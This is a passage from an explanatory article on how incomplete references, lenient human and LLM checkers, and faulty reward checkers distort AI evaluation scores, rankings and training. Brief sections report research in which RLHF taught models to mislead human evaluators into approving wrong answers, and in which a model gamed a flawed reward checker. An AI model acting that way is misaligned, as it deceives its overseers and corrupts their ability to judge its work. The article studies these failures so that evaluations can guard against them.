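A better model usually makes fewer true errors, which raises *v* even if the reference stays the same. System A had 12 correct unmatched pairs and 13 true errors. If a stronger model returned the same correct pairs but only 3 errors, *v* would rise from 0.48 to 0.80. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. This fits the same pattern, because unfair tasks make up more of what remains as models solve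 the fair ones.

This makes the GPT-3 figures a poor guide to current models. A current model would probably make fewer true errors on the same sentences, but it might also match the reference's wording more closely, which would remove some correct outputs from the unmatched group. *v* could therefore rise or fall.

The choice of which cases to check can affect the rate more than any of this. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, which is 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed and 16.4% of the benchmark. The rate also depends on the checkers' standard. Yen's figure depends on whether boxes around sky and walls count as correct, and Wadhwa and colleagues' rates would have been lower if the workers had also had to apply each dataset's rules.

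### Measuring the rate for a new task

Because *v* depends on the reference, the system and the rules for checking, evaluators cannot borrow it from another study. They need to draw a random sample from all of a system's unmatched outputs and have people check it against the source and the task rules. The margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*v* × (1 − *v*) / *n*)

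Here *n* is the number of outputs checked. If *v* is near 0.5, checking 100 outputs gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and checking 400 gives about 5 points. Checking 100 is often enough, because an error in *v* causes a smaller error in corrected precision.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. Outputs from the same document are often unmatched for the same reason, such as a type of side effect that the annotator always skipped, so it is better to check one output from each of 100 documents than five from each of 20. Evaluators who compare several systems need a separate sample for each, because the three versions of BART had very different rates on the same articles.

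Evaluators can also estimate how often the checkers are wrong by mixing in outputs already known to be correct or wrong. For system A, they can easily make wrong pairs by combining a drug from one report with a side effect from another. Suppose the checkers accept 10% of the known wrong pairs, 95% of the known correct ones and 50% of the real sample. The corrected estimate of *v* is then (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 0.47.

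For coding benchmarks, the sample should include failed patches from the whole benchmark, not just from the hardest tasks, and a similar number of patches that passed. Engineers would judge each patch against the task description without knowing whether it had passed. The failed patches would be used to estimate *v*, and the passing patches would show how often the tests accept a wrong patch.

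## Whether crediting these outputs changes rankings and training

Most people use a leaderboard to see which system is better, so the order matters more to them than the exact scores. An incomplete reference doesn't change the order if it lowers every system's score equally, but it can reverse the order if it mainly lowers the scores of the systems that find the most new items. Developers also use reference answers to train models, so marking a correct answer wrong can affect what a model learns.

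### Two systems that change places

System A, the LLM that lists drugs and side effects, returned 50 pairs. Of these, 25 matched the annotators' 40 and another 12 proved correct. Suppose system B is now more cautious and returns only 30 pairs. Of these, 25 match, and a checker finds the other five wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 50 | 30 |
| Correct outputs, including those missing from the original reference | 37 | 25 |
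| F1 against the original 40 pairs | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| F1 against the extended 52 pairs | 0.73 | 0.61 |

System B's F1 falls because the reference now contains 12 more pairs that system B missed. System A supplied all 12, but the comparison is fair because the checker applied the same standard to system B's unmatched pairs and found none to add to the reference.

System A stays ahead of system B however many correct pairs both systems missed. If the case reports contain *T* correct pairs in total, F1 is 74 / (50 + *T*) for system A and 50 / (30 + *T*) for system B. System A's F1 is higher whenever *T* is 12 or more, and *T* must be at least 52.

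System A overtakes system B once seven of its 25 unmatched pairs prove correct (*v* = 0.28), so it does not need all 12 additions.

The order would not have changed if the annotators' omissions had affected both systems equally. For example, if system B had returned the same 12 extra pairs on top of its 30, it would have led 0.61 to 0.56 on the original reference and 0.79 to 0.73 on the extended one.

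In practice, corrections often raise some systems' scores more than others. The revised DocRED test set raised the precision of one version of AutoRE far more than that of the other, and SQC-Score narrowed the gap between LLMs and specialised models on some tasks.

### Rankings under different assessors

Researchers usually compare two rankings of the same systems with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

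Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With 25 systems there are 300 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that 15 pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings. *NormasTCU* (2026), a dataset for testing search in Brazilian Portuguese, follows a rule of thumb from the NIST researcher Ellen Voorhees that rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 are equivalent in practice and those below 0.8 differ noticeably.

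*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that rankings are stable. For each topic in a TREC collection, three assessors independently judged which documents were relevant. They often disagreed, but their judgments produced very similar rankings of the retrieval systems. NIST gives a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings, which means about 3% of system pairs swapped order.

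*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with modern search systems. Eight researchers rejudged passages for 43 questions from 2019. Their agreement with the original assessors was poor, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.19 on a four-grade scale, but tau was still 0.897.

Some LLM-based systems were less stable than the rest. Those that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search fell significantly in rank. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions.

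Both experiments changed the relevance judgments of documents already in the pool but didn't add relevant documents from outside it. They are good evidence that rankings stay stable when people disagree about relevance, but weaker evidence that rankings stay stable when relevant documents are missing, because omissions can affect some systems much more than others.

### Filling gaps with LLM labels

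In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) created omissions in three years of TREC passage search data by randomly deleting up to 90% of the judgments that marked a passage as relevant. An LLM then judged the affected passages again, guided by two examples of each relevance grade.

They ranked the systems by nDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting the most relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. The table shows the tau between that ranking and the one from the full judgments, after 90% of the relevant judgments had gone:

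| TREC year | GPT-3.5 fills the gaps | Vicuña-7B fills the gaps | Gaps count as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.927 | 0.862 | 0.624 |
| 2020 | 0.934 | 0.893 | 0.720 |
| 2021 | 0.923 | 0.871 | 0.508 |

Upadhyay and colleagues report averages of 0.92 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for Vicuña-7B, a small open model. These are good results for such old models. Without the repair, between 14% and 25% of pairs swapped (last column), so very large gaps can disturb a ranking even when they are random.

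The simulation has two weaknesses. Random deletion spreads the gaps across systems more evenly than real omissions might. The models may also have seen the public TREC judgments during training.

To test for this, Upadhyay and colleagues used newer data from 2023 to score BM25, a standard keyword search method. BM25 scored 0.263 with the full judgments, 0.272 with GPT-3.5's labels and 0.155 with Vicuña's. In this small test, GPT-3.5's labels gave a score close to the one from the full judgments, but Vicuña's made BM25 look far worse than it was.

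An LLM's labels can also be unfair if they fill gaps for only one system. In the tests on conversational search, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (*Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, 2024) found that the more gaps a system had, the further it moved from its original rank, because GPT-3.5's labels were more generous than the human assessors'.

When GPT-3.5 rejudged the whole pool, its lenient labels applied to every system. With its best prompt, tau ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across measures, even though its kappa with the human labels was only 0.27. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore advise having the LLM relabel everything when a new system has many gaps.

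Results from 2026 still vary. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a tau of 0.90 to 0.93 between rankings from human and LLM judgments. In *NormasTCU*, tau was only 0.79 to 0.87 for the share of relevant documents in the top ten, and some LLMs' labels caused several swaps among the top four systems.

Tau gives every pair of systems the same weight, so a high value can hide such swaps. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that practitioners usually want to compare a few of the best systems, and that LLM judgments have not reliably identified the best ones.

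### What BRIDGE added

In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in search benchmarks. They took 3,657 questions for which annotators had marked 6,976 passages as relevant, fewer than two per question, and collected the top ten passages from each of 25 search systems. Three LLMs screened these passages and discarded one only if all three considered it irrelevant. This left 116,622 question-passage pairs.

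To judge them, Ban and colleagues used a method called DREAM, in which two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate each pair:

1. One copy starts from the position that the passage is relevant, and the other from the position that it is not.
2. Each receives the question, its accepted answers, the passage and the opposing position. It must quote the deciding evidence and give a verdict.
3. If the verdicts agree, the debate ends. Otherwise, each copy receives the other's reasoning and gives a second verdict.
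4. If they still disagree, three crowd workers read the passage and the debate, and the majority decides.

The first round settled about 90% of the pairs. People decided only 4,056, or 3.5%. The process found 29,824 relevant passages that the original benchmarks had missed, more than four times as many as those benchmarks had included. Ban and colleagues call the extended benchmark BRIDGE.

Some of the additions are probably wrong. Ban and colleagues tested DREAM on 700 pairs that experts had labelled. When the two copies agreed, they correctly accepted 98.4% of the relevant passages and correctly rejected 91.9% of the irrelevant ones. A single LLM rejected only 50.2% of the irrelevant ones, so the debate helped. If DREAM wrongly accepted the same 8.1% of irrelevant passages in the full set, about 7,600 of the 29,824 additions, roughly a quarter, would be errors.

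The missing passages made up 6.5% of the top-ten results for Contriever, an older system, but 22.3% for MuGI, which uses an LLM to rewrite the question before a BM25 search. The table shows Hit@10, the share of questions for which a system's top ten includes at least one relevant passage. The original scores come from subtracting the published gains, and the ranks are based on the rounded scores.

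| System | Original Hit@10 | Hit@10 on BRIDGE | Original rank | Rank on BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| ANCE with MonoT5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 2 | 2 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.65 | 0.77 | Joint 6 | Joint 9 |
| ANCE | 0.57 | 0.74 | Joint 13 | 15 |
| BM25 with MuGI | 0.51 | 0.75 | Joint 17 | Joint 12 |
| SBERT | 0.48 | 0.66 | 19 | 21 |
| BM25 with HyDE | 0.40 | 0.67 | 23 | 20 |
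| Contriever | 0.31 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |

Ban and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 systems changed rank, but most moved only a few places, and the top two and bottom two stayed where they were. Only 13 of the 300 pairs of systems clearly reversed, and tau is about 0.88. The three systems that rewrite questions with an LLM gained the most, 0.24 to 0.27, compared with an average of 0.17.

The change is larger than average on the 550 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches. Arctic originally scored 0.57 on these questions and tied for tenth. On BRIDGE, it scores 0.89 and ties for first with three other systems. Anyone choosing a system from the original MS MARCO results alone would probably have passed over Arctic.

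The effect of crediting these outputs also depends on the measure. Hit@10 rose for every system, but nDCG@10 fell for most of them because it compares a system's results with the best possible ranking, and the additions made that ranking harder to match. Recall fell for a similar reason when Heng and colleagues extended DocRED.

All 25 systems contributed to BRIDGE, so none faced the disadvantage a later system might. Ban and colleagues also scored each system using only the other systems' additions. As more systems contributed, leaving out a system's own additions changed its score less. BRIDGE should therefore be reasonably fair to new systems that resemble these 25, though a system with a very different approach could still find relevant passages that all of them missed.

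### Correct answers that training punishes

Developers often train LLMs on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and a checker compares each final answer with a reference answer. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the checker rejects a correct answer, researchers call that answer a "false negative", although F1 would count it as a false positive.

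In GRPO, a common training method, the signal for each attempt depends on the rest of its group:

signal = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. If the checker accepts both, each gets a signal of +1.73, which makes similar answers more likely. If it rejects one of them because of its format, that attempt gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so training discourages a correct answer. If it rejects both, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

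*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. A small LLM attempted more than 250,000 problems four times each, and a widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of its answers. Two other LLMs both judged 87,000 of these correct, which gives a *v* of 0.385. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and found only one that was wrong.

The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all responses. Most of the answers it counts were rewordings of the reference, such as an inequality where the reference had an interval.

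The checker also wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts during training on a set of hard problems. Early in training, it found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when the LLMs checked them. The model could therefore learn nothing from about 15% of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

The share of correct answers that rule-based checkers accept depends heavily on the subject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one of them, rule-based checkers accepted on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

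### How much repair helps

Xu and colleagues built a small model, also called TinyV, that looks again at every answer the rule-based checker rejects. It adds about 6% to the training time. They trained two models with and without it and tested them on four sets of problems. The scores are percentages:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
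|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three sets, the average gain was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second.

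However, an LLM graded HardVerify-Math, while the rule-based checker graded the other three sets. A model trained with that checker alone had learned to write answers in a form the checker accepts, which may have raised its scores on those three sets. The benefit of the repair could therefore be larger than those scores suggest.

Other repairs have brought small gains. Gupta and Joshi describe a much more accurate checker that improved results by only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards, and a combination of rules and a model that added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

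One reason is that training can tolerate many random errors. In one cited experiment, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by building specific faults into a checker for simple tasks. When the checker rejected correct answers across a whole domain, progress stalled. When it rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. The worst fault rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python" and cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

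A lenient checker is therefore riskier in training than in evaluation. Crediting a few wrong outputs slightly inflates an evaluation score, but in training it can teach the model to produce more outputs like them. Before using a repair such as TinyV, developers need to know how many wrong answers it accepts. Xu and colleagues do not report this for TinyV itself.

These experiments deal mainly with problems that have one correct answer, so they provide little evidence about omissions from a list. If developers rewarded a model for its F1 against an incomplete list, the model would presumably learn to leave out whatever the annotators had skipped, as classifiers trained on those annotators' labels do.

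### How to check a particular leaderboard

Evaluators can first test whether checking the unmatched outputs could reverse the order of two systems. They count all of the lower-ranked system's unmatched outputs as correct and none of the leader's. If the leader stays ahead, checking can't reverse the order, as long as the matched outputs are correct. System B's lead fails this test because system A would overtake it with an F1 of 0.87 if all 25 of A's unmatched pairs were correct.

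Evaluators need to estimate *v* separately for each system if the correction could reverse their order. Suppose system C has a precision of 0.60 and system D has 0.64. If *v* is 0.3 for both, their corrected precisions are 0.72 and 0.75, and system D stays ahead. If *v* is 0.45 for system C and still 0.3 for system D, system C's corrected precision is 0.78 and it ranks above system D.

Checking 100 outputs from each system would not settle this second case, because the corrected lead is about 3 points and the margin of error on the difference is about 5. With 400 from each, the margin falls to about 2.5 points, which is smaller than the lead. Systems with close scores therefore need larger samples than systems that are far apart, and the leading systems often have close scores.

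To correct F1 as well, evaluators have to add every system's correct outputs to one extended reference, merge duplicates, and rescore all the systems. If Zobel's test shows that a system's lead depends on items that no other system found, a second group of checkers should review those items first.

When a checker supplies training rewards, developers can sample both the answers it rejects and the answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often it wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because these error rates can shift as the model's answers change.

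## Whether the people and models who check outputs can be trusted

Correcting a score for answers that the annotators missed requires trusting the people or models that judge the unmatched outputs. If they accept wrong outputs too easily, the corrected score will be too high instead of too low.

There is good reason to worry that checkers will accept an LLM's wrong answers, because these are usually fluent and the LLM can give a plausible reason for almost any of them. A checker can accept such an answer just because it seems reasonable, but to reject it they have to find where it departs from the source, which can mean rereading a whole document to confirm that something isn't there.

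### Why checking only the unmatched outputs can only raise the score

Corrected precision adds the accepted outputs to the matches without removing any, so it can never be lower than the original. If all 25 unmatched pairs from system A, the LLM that lists drugs and side effects, were wrong, checkers who accept 20% of wrong pairs would credit five of them. Precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 entirely because of the checkers' mistakes. The checkers also wouldn't review the 25 matched pairs, some of which may be wrong because the reference contains errors.

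Medical researchers have the same problem, because they often have to compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect established one. In discrepancy analysis, they run a further test only on the patients for whom the two disagree, so they miss any mistake that both tests make. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, says this method is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

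Researchers can still learn from the disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for microbes in joint fluid, investigated the conflicting results and reported the findings, but did not recalculate the test's accuracy. Evaluators of LLMs can similarly publish the original F1 next to the corrected one.

### People who see a model's answer first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model's suggestions influence annotators. In the main task, five crowd workers labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and health in New York, using 20 themes. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

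The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole gain came from the change in the reference. Some of the suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked, but the experiment can't show how many. An evaluator who had collected only the labels made with suggestions would have had no warning that the suggestions affected the score.

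Experts also show this effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to paragraphs of transcripts, and their agreement with an LLM rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

In both experiments, people chose the labels themselves. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task that was closer to checking and had right answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for carbon dioxide emissions that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants only had to say whether the figure was right. Others also had to correct any figure they rejected, and this group accepted more wrong suggestions.

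This suggests that rejecting an output should take no more work than accepting it. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's annotators had to give a reason when they called a critical question invalid. The reasons are useful, but having to give them could have discouraged annotators from rejecting questions. Asking for a reason for both verdicts would avoid this problem.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Attitude predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. An estimate of *v*, the share of unmatched outputs that are correct, may therefore depend on who volunteers to check them.

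Training can also make a model's mistakes harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. In one test, evaluators had three minutes to read a passage and decide whether to believe a model's answer and its argument for it, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate, and evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones. The models are old, but the result is a reason to retest checkers whenever the model changes.

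### LLM judges that accept too much

Using an LLM judge avoids human fatigue but not leniency. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Many different comments could be valid, as with most open-ended tasks. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the LLMs, and 14 LLMs then judged it.

The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of how well judges caught invalid comments, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid and a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

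Unmatched outputs usually contain a much larger share of errors, so the same leniency would inflate their measured accuracy more. If 30% of them were correct, a judge that accepted 96% of correct outputs and 75% of wrong ones would accept 81% of all unmatched outputs.

GPT-5, a more recent judge, was also lenient. When it checked medical notes for *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, while all of its negative verdicts were right. Its agreement with the human annotator looked respectable, with a kappa of 0.72, because kappa does not show whether the errors are all in the same direction.

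The instructions were part of the problem. GPT-5 had to return a positive verdict if a reader could reasonably guess the diagnosis, and it had to count symptoms as evidence. Of the 18 positive verdicts that relied on symptoms alone, only three were right, compared with 29 of the other 33. The researchers had also used GPT-5 to decide which patients really had each diagnosis. They reviewed 186 of those labels that were based only on symptoms and reversed 118. GPT-5's reliance on symptoms had therefore affected both the reference and the scoring.

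### A judge that passed its test

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) tested its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, before using it. A merge conflict occurs when two programmers change the same lines of a program and somebody has to combine their edits. The judge compared each proposed solution with the one the developers had chosen.

Shen first had it judge 292 solutions that conventional merging tools had produced and people had already labelled. It accepted 117 of the 181 good solutions and none of the 111 bad ones, so it was strict. Shen concluded that its acceptances could be trusted and that the scores it gave would be lower bounds.

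The judge then assessed 132 solutions by two LLMs. A simple program also checked whether each solution left the code structurally valid. Five did not, because the code either could not be parsed or declared the same thing twice. The judge had accepted four of the five.

The judge can still be useful, but its four errors show that its perfect record did not carry over to the new solutions. Even on the original kind of solution, where it rejected all 111 bad ones, its false acceptance rate could be as high as about 3%. The new solutions came from LLMs, whose mistakes may look different from those of merging tools. The judge also saw only the disputed section of code, so it may have been unable to detect a clash with the rest of the file. Shen recommends leaving structural checks to a program, which is faster and does not make this kind of error.

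### Judges that overrule the reference

An LLM judge may also ignore the material it is supposed to use. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. For example, if the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be Jens Lehmann. The judge's task was to compare each answer with the reference, so it should then have accepted "Lehmann" and rejected "Buffon".

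Thirteen LLMs judged answers to questions from four datasets. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five of them when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. SciQ contains science questions, and many PopQA questions are about who did something.

| Judge | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, replaced reference | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
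| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 99.2 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 98.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 99.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing on the altered SciQ questions, where half of the answers matched the reference. The most common mistake was rejecting an answer that agreed with the replaced reference. Firmer instructions narrowed GPT-4o's gap on SciQ from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.

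GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset in Lee and colleagues' tests, which doesn't support their description of the problem as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. The reasoning version of Qwen3 also did much better than the ordinary one. The problem may be minor for evaluators who use a recent judge, though they should test for it.

Overruling the reference can be reasonable because references contain errors, but the evaluator then no longer knows what the score measures.

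When the reference was replaced with a wrong answer that the judge itself had given, the judge applied it almost as accurately as the original reference. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is checking would therefore probably accept the resulting errors.

### Judges that favour systems like themselves

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* gives evidence of such shared preferences in document search. In its experiment, seven LLM-based systems reordered the first 100 results of a keyword search. For comparison, the researchers made a "perfect" ranking by sorting the same results by human assessors' grades.

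On the 2019 questions, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 by the human grades, and the best LLM-based system scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the perfect ranking scored 0.864, and all seven LLM-based systems beat it, scoring 0.881 to 0.947. Six of the seven did not use Gemini, so the advantage was not limited to systems from the judge's own model family.

The perfect ranking is based on the assessors' grades, so it is perfect only by their standards. The reversal shows that the judge and the LLM-based systems rated relevance similarly to each other and differently from the assessors. It doesn't prove that those systems were worse for users. The score of the perfect ranking barely changed when another Gemini model rewrote the passages, so the judge did not simply prefer text written by an LLM.

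LLM labels can also exaggerate differences between systems. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, examined pairs of search systems with no significant difference under human labels. GPT-4's labels showed a significant difference for 36% to 67% of these pairs, depending on the year, even with the same number of questions. However, GPT-4 and the human assessors had labelled different questions, and two groups of people labelling different questions would also have disagreed on some pairs.

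### Why a panel of judges helps only a little

Having several judges vote helps only if they make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), LLMs picked the better of two answers. The estimated correlation between votes was 0.94 to 0.97 when all the votes came from one Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 when they came from one MiniMax model. With a correlation of 0.7, the average of five votes is about as informative as 1.3 independent votes.

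Jain and colleagues' 14 judges came from several companies, but a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid comments. That rule suits lenient judges better, but it still let through more than two thirds of invalid comments.

### Estimating precision from a sample

Even an unreliable checker can be useful if evaluators know how often the checker is wrong. Suppose a system returns 1,000 outputs, of which 400 match the reference. Checkers read a random sample of 100 from the other 600 and accept 40, so the estimate of *v* is 0.40:

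Precision = (400 + 0.40 × 600) / 1,000 = 0.64

The margin of error for *v* is 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100), or about 0.10. Since *v* applies to 60% of the outputs, the margin for precision is about 0.06, which gives a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.70.

This interval covers only the uncertainty from checking a random sample of outputs. It assumes that the checkers are always right, and checking more outputs would narrow it without making the checkers more accurate.

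### Correcting for the checkers' mistakes

Now suppose that the checkers accept 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. The outputs they accept are a mixture of the two:

Accepted share = 0.90 × *v* + 0.20 × (1 − *v*)

The accepted share is 0.40, so the equation can be solved for *v*:

*v* = (accepted share − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

*v* = (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.29

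Precision is then (400 + 0.29 × 600) / 1,000, or 0.57 instead of 0.64. In a sample of 100, about 29 outputs are correct, and the checkers accept 26 of them. They also accept 14 of the 71 wrong ones, so more than a third of the 40 outputs they accept are wrong.

The formula comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a poor estimate of the share who have it, and explained how to adjust it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same adjustment to LLM judges. Evaluators estimate the two acceptance rates by running the judge on a calibration set of outputs that people have already labelled.

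The correction widens the interval for precision to between 0.49 and 0.65 if the two rates are known exactly, and to between about 0.46 and 0.68 if they are estimated from 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs. Almost all of the uncertainty added by estimating the rates comes from the false acceptance rate, because most of the unmatched outputs in this example are wrong. A calibration set for such a task should therefore contain more wrong outputs than correct ones.

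*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the method to study reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs. They calculated the intervals by repeatedly redrawing both the papers and GPT-5.4's error rates at random, so the intervals include the uncertainty about those rates.

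### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the difference between the two acceptance rates, so it becomes unstable when they are close together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then become very wide. For example, a judge might accept 96% of correct outputs and 75% of wrong ones. If it accepted 81 of 100 outputs, the corrected *v* would be about 0.3, with a margin of error of more than 0.35 even if both rates were known exactly. That result would be compatible with a true share of correct outputs anywhere from zero to nearly two thirds.

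A judge can also miss most of what it is looking for. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge looking for defects in conversations between customers and an AI agent caught only about a fifth of the known patterns. For one system, it reported no defects. No formula can recover the true number from zero reports, and the paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge does not show how common defects are.

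The correction also assumes that the error rates from the calibration set apply to the outputs being evaluated. Jain and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption when the outputs come from a new model. The RLHF experiment shows that it can also fail for human evaluators, who accepted more wrong answers after the model's training than before.

An alternative called PPI++ avoids borrowing error rates from another system. Experts label a sample of the system's own outputs, the judge labels all of them, and the judge's results adjust the experts' estimate:

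*v* = experts' accepted share + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share in the experts' sample)

Suppose experts accept 30% of a sample of 100 unmatched outputs, and the judge accepts 42% of the same sample and 40% of all 600. The sample seems to contain slightly more good outputs than the rest, so the estimate should be a little lower than 30%. With λ set to 1, it is 0.30 + (0.40 − 0.42), or 0.28. Evaluators choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A poor judge gets a λ near 0, so it can't do much harm, but evaluators still need experts for every new system.

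### Safeguards and the reason for each

Most safeguards either make checkers less likely to accept a wrong output or make it possible to measure how often they do.

| Safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hide which system produced each output | Checkers may be kinder to a system that they built or expect to win |
| Hide whether the output matched the reference | Checkers who know that they are looking for missed answers may try to find some |
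| Show the model's explanation only after the verdict | A good argument can make a wrong answer convincing |
| Make both verdicts equally laborious | People avoid the verdict that creates more work |
| Mix in known errors | The share accepted gives the false acceptance rate |
| Mix in answers written by people | If checkers reject many of them, their standard differs from the annotators' |
| Check a sample of matched outputs | The score can then fall as well as rise |
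| Apply the same check to every system | A system whose outputs nobody rechecks cannot gain any credit |
| Leave to a program whatever a program can test | A parser does not find broken code persuasive |

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators label short texts by what they reveal about the speaker. They see a model's labels only after recording their own, so those labels can't influence their first judgement but can still help them find what they missed. In one case, they missed the label "vegetarian", which the model had rightly given to an Italian sentence meaning that something doesn't look vegetarian.

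The known errors used to test checkers have to resemble the errors that the system makes. A drug from one report paired with a side effect from another is easy to create, but checkers would probably reject it easily too, which would make them look stricter than they are. Errors that the system made and that experts rejected after a thorough examination give a fairer estimate of how strict checkers are.

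Checking the matched outputs can noticeably change the estimated precision. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose the same checkers also read 100 of the 400 matched ones and accept 83. The formula gives (0.83 − 0.20) / 0.70, so about 90% of the matches are correct, and precision falls from 0.57 to 0.53.

Checking every system's outputs in the same way would have answered the main doubt about Wadhwa and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with earlier systems. But a judge that applies the same rules to every system can still favour those that resemble it, so evaluators need a separate acceptance rate for each system.

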